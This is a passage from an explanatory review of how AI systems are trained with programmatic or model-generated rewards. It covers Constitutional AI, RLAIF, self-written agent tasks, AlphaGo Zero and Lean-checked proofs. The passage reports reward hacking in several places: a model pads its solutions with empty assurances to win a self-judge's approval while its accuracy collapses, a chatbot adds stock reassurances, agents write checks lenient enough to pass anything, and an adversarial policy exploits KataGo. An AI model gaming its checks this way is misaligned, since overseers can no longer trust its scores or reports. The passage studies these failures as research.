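Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the problems in the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It could not do this for any problem in a benchmark published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

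*Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open, because another group found gains on other models and thought the algorithm's bias was too small to matter. Either way, a rise in this model's score is weak evidence that a reward taught it anything, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control. Shafayat and colleagues' result is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, since they saw much the same pattern of gains and collapse in a second, more general model.

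### Feedback from a model under written principles

A model can also judge outputs against principles that people have written. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and used it to make a chatbot less harmful.

1. The chatbot answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers.
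2. A model read pairs of new answers together with a principle and chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for RL.

People still wrote the principles. The reward model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of how helpful answers were and about 183,000 AI comparisons of how harmless they were. At the same level of helpfulness, the resulting chatbot was less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone. With too much training, however, it began to add stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful requests, which is a familiar sign of overoptimisation.

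Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers were harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels. Both this study and Anthropic's used models that are now several generations old, but they showed that AI labels could replace many human ones without an obvious loss.

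Developers now routinely use such feedback in training. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that gives reasons for them. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and to rank possible answers. People still decide what the document contains, but they no longer judge each answer, so they may not notice when the model's reading of a principle differs from theirs.

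Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how reliable a written standard remains under long optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their standard was a single question, "Is the answer correct?" A model with 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems and was then asked this question about each solution. The more likely it was to answer yes, the more reward it earned. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

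When training continued, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one. Adding three other models as judges smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse, because most of them also rewarded the assurances. Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly enough. As in Wang's arithmetic experiment, a small amount of real verification made a large difference, but here it needed no special weighting.

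A model's judgements of its own answers can be more robust when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers into expressions meant to equal a target, then judged whether they did. The judgements became less accurate after about 200 steps, as training pushed the model towards exploiting them. Their accuracy later recovered, and the model's true performance kept improving.

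### Agents that write their own tasks and tests

A program can apply a standard more consistently than a model can, but somebody has to write the program. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the agent write it. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as challenger, explored environments such as a simulated online shop and wrote tasks for itself, each with a program to check the result. The same model then attempted the tasks and trained on the attempts that passed.

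On test tasks the model had not written, its average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own attempts by reading them, reached 12.9%.

The agent's checks were often faulty, so the researchers added automatic filters. One researcher inspected 50 attempts for each version to see what got through the filters.

| What each task had to include | Tasks that passed the filter | What the audit found |
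|---|---|---|
| An instruction and a working check | 47.7% | many tasks were impossible |
| Also an example solution that passes the check | 9.5% | fewer impossible tasks, but more checks that were too lenient |
| Also three failed attempts that the check rejects | 5.2% | no undeserved passes, but some impossible tasks remained |

The second row shows how a sensible filter, keeping only tasks whose check accepts the agent's example solution, can increase the share of useless checks. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them have a check that accepts anything. All 50 pass the filter. If the agent's solution works for only 5% of the other 950 tasks, about 48 of those pass. Tasks with useless checks have then gone from 5% of the original set to just over half of those kept. Requiring each check to reject three failed attempts removes these tasks.

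Most of the remaining faults were in the instructions. One task asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The program could not detect this because the mistake was an omission. The audit was also small. If one in 20 attempts had wrongly passed, a sample of 50 would have included none of them about 8% of the time.

When a model sets its own tasks, those tasks can also come to reinforce its errors. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes runs in which this happened and proposes strictly filtering new tasks before the model trains on them.

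### AlphaGo Zero

In board games, nobody has to write a separate checker, because the rules already determine who has won. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind used this in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

1. In each position, a neural network estimated the chance of winning and suggested moves, and a search explored how the game might continue.
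2. The program played the moves that the search favoured until the game ended. The winner earned +1 and the loser −1.
3. The network learned to predict both the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

Earlier versions had begun by imitating games between human experts.

| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero's training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 |
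| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 40 days, 29 million games | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee also had an older design, so its defeat does not isolate the effect of training on human games. For a fairer test, the researchers trained a network with the same design as the self-taught one on expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it.

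AlphaGo Zero also trained using its own estimates of who was winning, but the rules of Go determined the winner of each finished game. When the network gave a high chance of winning to the side that lost, the next update corrected the estimate. A model trained on its own votes has no independent result to correct its errors.

Removing people did no harm because winning under the rules was the whole aim. Human games had only helped the program learn to win faster, and imitating them tied it to human habits. The proxy and the true objective were the same, so no amount of optimisation could make them diverge. Programs also computed exact rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for coding agents, but those rewards covered only part of what people wanted.

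Even a perfect reward corrects a system's behaviour only in situations that occur in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that also learned mainly from games against itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. It did so by creating positions that KataGo had seldom met in its own games.

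### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has a similar check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. According to He and colleagues, a proof may take a mathematician years to find but Lean can check it in seconds, and Lean does not become less reliable as proofs become more sophisticated. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean's language. A mistranslated problem did limited harm because it was still a definite mathematical question, and Lean could still check proofs of it correctly.

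By 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* reports that this proof also came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. These results show that people can rely on a proof without having judged each step, though we can't tell from them which rewards trained the models.

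People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a correct but worthless proof. Rewarding a system for accepted proofs therefore encourages it to find such mistakes.

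Lean can also confirm a theorem that isn't the one people care about most, so people still have to judge which theorem answers their question. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, allowed an outside force. Terence Tao's account of later work describes a separate proof, by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that the fluid's speed can become infinite without one.

In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. This proof also went to a committee of five outside experts, who accepted it in November but objected that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.
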